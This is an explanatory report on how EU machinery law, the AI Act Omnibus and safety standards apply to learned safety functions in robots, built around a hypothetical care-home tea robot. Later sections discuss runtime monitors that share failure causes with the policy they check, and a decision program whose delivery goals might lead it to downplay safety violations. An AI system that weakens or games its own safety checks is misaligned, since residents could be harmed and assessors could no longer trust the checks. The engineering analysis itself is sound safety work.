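Manufacturers assess many kinds of machine themselves and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine meets EU requirements. For riskier categories they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to do the assessment. Mahler explains that these categories include AI systems with learning capabilities that perform safety functions. The European Union puts a category on the stricter of its two lists if the inherent risk is serious and, for example, no agreed standard covers it or the methods for assessing the risk are uncertain. Both conditions seem to hold for learned safety functions.

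Whether a learned model triggers an outside assessment on this ground depends on the job it does. If the model plans the tea run and a fixed monitor stops the arm near people, the monitor performs the safety function, so the model doesn't trigger an assessment. If the model itself detects the person and stops the arm, it triggers one. A model that developers froze before delivery is a harder case. Because it no longer changes in use, a manufacturer might argue that it isn't "self-evolving", but a notified body might well disagree. Asking one early would be cheaper than withdrawing the product later.

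This gives manufacturers a reason to describe a learned check as a convenience. Google DeepMind already states that a person-detection feature in its earlier models is not safety-rated, which is honest, but a care home might rely on such a feature anyway. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to its AI laws, limits the effect of such descriptions under the AI Act. The provider's intended purpose determines whether an AI system performs a safety function, and a system used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its provider calls it.

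### Whether the AI Act's logging duties apply

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months. Before the Omnibus, these requirements were due to apply directly to learned safety components in robots, alongside the Machinery Regulation.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including those on logging, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace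 safety in Europe, reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, the only logs that EU machinery law requires for a robot will therefore be the one-year and five-year records.

Two kinds of robot could still fall directly under the AI Act:

- **A robot that is also a medical device.** Medical devices stayed in the part of the list where the Act applies directly, from 2 August 2028. A robot that only carries tea is probably not a medical device, but one that also monitors a patient's condition might be.
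- **A robot that reads emotions.** The Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use in its own right, whatever product contains it, and those rules apply from 2 December 2027. A companion robot that estimates a resident's mood from her face could face direct logging duties before a robot that could scald her.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the move because it pushes AI in machinery towards sector rules instead of the Act's general ones. The European Union requires the new rules to give a level of protection consistent with the Act, and EUROGIP notes that their real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The concern has some basis, since Mahler describes the Machinery Regulation as focused on health and safety, while the AI Act also considers human rights, and the Commission has to add "health and safety requirements". The Omnibus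 lists the provisions that the new rules must reflect, but leaves out the Act's separate duty on organisations that use an AI system to keep the logs under their control, so a care home may have no logging duty of its own.

### Which standards fit the tea robot

Manufacturers usually show that they meet the law by following technical standards. If a product complies with a standard that the EU has formally recognised, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The main standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218:2025, which has one part for the robot and another for its application. It states its requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the previous edition did, but it doesn't cover care homes.

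A balancing humanoid doesn't fit ISO 10218 well even in a factory, because it can't simply cut its power. The ISO 25785-1 project is meant to fill that gap. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, in which national experts comment on the text. According to press reports, publication is expected around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The ISO draft covers only the robot, and a second part will cover its integration into a workplace.

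The draft won't help a care home either, because it excludes robots in non-industrial environments. ISO points to other standards for those, and the closest fit for the tea robot is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. But that standard addresses physical hazards and contains little that would settle a dispute over consent. A humanoid in a care home therefore needs evidence that it meets both a service-robot standard for the setting and whatever balance requirements the industrial project eventually sets.

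IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users, certifiers and accident investigators. A certifier can test whether a robot answers "why did you do that?" or keeps the records that an investigator needs. A robot could score well and still injure people, because the standard measures how well others can find out what it did.

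In 2026, China published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. The system is a plan of which standards the country needs and how they fit together, and safety and ethics form one of its main parts. The plan may lead to requirements for ethical checks, but a robot can't be tested against the plan itself.

### An assurance case for the tea

When no single standard fits, a manufacturer can present an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Each claim rests on evidence that an assessor can challenge. The sketch below is for the tea robot and uses invented evidence.

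The main claim is that the robot may serve hot tea to the 12 residents on the nurses' list, indoors, during the day, with a carer on the same floor.

1  It never releases a cup above the agreed temperature.
   Evidence: two thermometers; calculated failure rate, level d

2  It can always stop before it hits anyone.
   Evidence: certified distance monitor; tests with a full cup

3  Its rules do not conflict, and they cover every listed harm.
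   Evidence: software check; review by nurses and residents

4  It offers a lid to anyone whose hands shake.
   Evidence: tremor model tested on 400 people; 98% recognised

5  Anyone who gets an open cup understands the risk and wants it.
   Evidence: the robot's recording of a spoken "yes"
   *** WEAKEST LINK ***

6  After a veto, the tea ends up somewhere safe.
   Evidence: trials of each fallback, including unanswered calls
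```

Claim 4 has a known error rate, and a nurse can reduce the damage from errors by entering each resident's tremor in the care record. Claim 5 is weaker because its evidence doesn't establish it. A recording shows that the resident said yes when the robot asked, but she may have misheard the question, agreed out of politeness or forgotten that the cup has no lid. More tests on the arm would not strengthen this claim.

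The manufacturer could avoid the problem by lowering the temperature in claim 1 until a spill can't burn anyone, so that an error about consent would no longer cause an injury. But the resident would then get lukewarm tea instead of the hot tea they asked for.

A better solution is for a nurse to discuss the risk with the resident and record her decision with an expiry date. The robot then only has to confirm that the record exists, is current and belongs to the right person. An assessor can examine how nurses make and review these decisions, as an auditor examines other parts of their work. The drawback is that a resident whose record has expired, or who changes her mind at night, has to wait for somebody to update it.

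The main claim is deliberately narrow. If the home adds a thirteenth resident with dementia or runs the robot at night, the evidence no longer supports using it, even though the robot itself has not changed.

### Keeping the checker separate from the controller

An assessor will also want to know whether a single fault could make both the robot's controller and its checker fail. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake in one handover in 100, and the checker misses one such mistake in 100. If the errors are independent, the checker misses a dangerous mistake about once in 10,000 handovers. If one in ten of the controller's mistakes has a cause that also misleads the checker, such as glare on a shared camera, the rate rises to about one in 900. Improving the checker would barely help, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared cause.

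In several newer designs, the safety check depends heavily on the system it checks. The filter by Park and colleagues uses the attention of the policy it is meant to restrain to determine which object the robot may touch. If the policy targets the wrong object, the filter will probably allow the robot to touch it. Gemini Robotics ER 2 both plans the task and refuses unsafe steps, so misunderstanding the scene can affect both functions.

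Separate sensors, separate processors and different software reduce this risk but have drawbacks. A small monitor with its own distance sensor is the easiest to keep separate. An ethical check is harder to separate because it needs the same understanding of the scene as the planner. Two models from different companies might still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. Independent systems also need an agreed order of command. Volvo's emergency braking was off in Uber's test car partly because there was no such order.

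### What happens after an update

A certificate applies to the robot that the assessor examined. The European Union treats a later change as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the machine's safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable and strong. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again.

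This definition works well when a factory bolts a bigger gripper onto an arm, but it is less clear for software. Suppose a care home edits a rule so that the robot serves open cups. The edit increases the risk, but if the only sensible remedy is to change the rule back, the machine needs no new protective device and the edit may not meet the definition. The ban on hazardous rule changes would then have to cover it.

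If a robot's veto relies on a cloud model, the supplier can replace the model overnight and change how the veto works without anyone touching the robot. The duty to identify safety software covers software "installed on" the machine, which a cloud model arguably isn't. A manufacturer that relies on such a model for safety should have a contract that stops the supplier from changing the version without its agreement, and should test each new version before the robots use it.

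Updates also invalidate evidence from testing. If a manufacturer changes its learned check every month and wants to show level d by testing alone, each version needs three million failure-free hours within that month. This would take about 12,500 robots working eight hours a day, and testing would finish only when the next version was due.

A small monitor has a strong practical advantage because its assessment remains valid after the robot's policy is retrained, as long as the new policy can't alter or bypass the monitor. An AI model that makes the safety decision needs a new assessment after each retraining, or at least a convincing argument that nothing relevant has changed.

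### Robots that certify themselves

Even if a robot's software doesn't change, its sensors drift, its joints wear and care home staff move the furniture. Fisher and colleagues propose that the robot check whether it is still within the limits under which it was certified. They call this self-certification, although the robot doesn't issue itself a new certificate. If it is about to leave its certified limits, it has to act to stop the problem getting worse.

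The design gives the robot four models. A safety model holds the limits and assumptions from the original certification, and a self model describes what each part should be doing. The other two cover the robot's tasks and its interactions with people. Monitors compare these models with what is happening, and a decision-making program chooses a response.

In their example, an unmanned aircraft must report its status at least once a second. Its antenna is damaged, so a monitor concludes that the aircraft can no longer meet this requirement and alerts the decision program. If the program finds that the antenna can still send and has only stopped receiving, the flight can continue. Otherwise, the program might find another way to report, or the aircraft might have to make an emergency landing.

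For the tea robot, the safety model would include the list of residents, the temperature limit and the assumption that a carer is on the same floor. If the thermometer slowed from its normal twenty reports a second to ten, the robot would stop serving hot drinks and request maintenance. Fisher and colleagues concede that a sensor that reports wrong values on time is often harder to detect.

The proposal fits the Machinery Regulation reasonably well, because the robot monitors its limits without changing them. Letting the decision program judge how serious a violation is would be more contentious. That program's goals also reward delivering the tea, so an assessor might insist that certain violations trigger the fallback automatically. The paper describes a design but doesn't test it on a robot.

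Someone also has to turn the certification documents into monitors. Fisher and colleagues expect to do this by hand at first, because safety cases are long and informal. If the documents never mention that residents share rooms, no monitor will check which resident is reaching for the cup.
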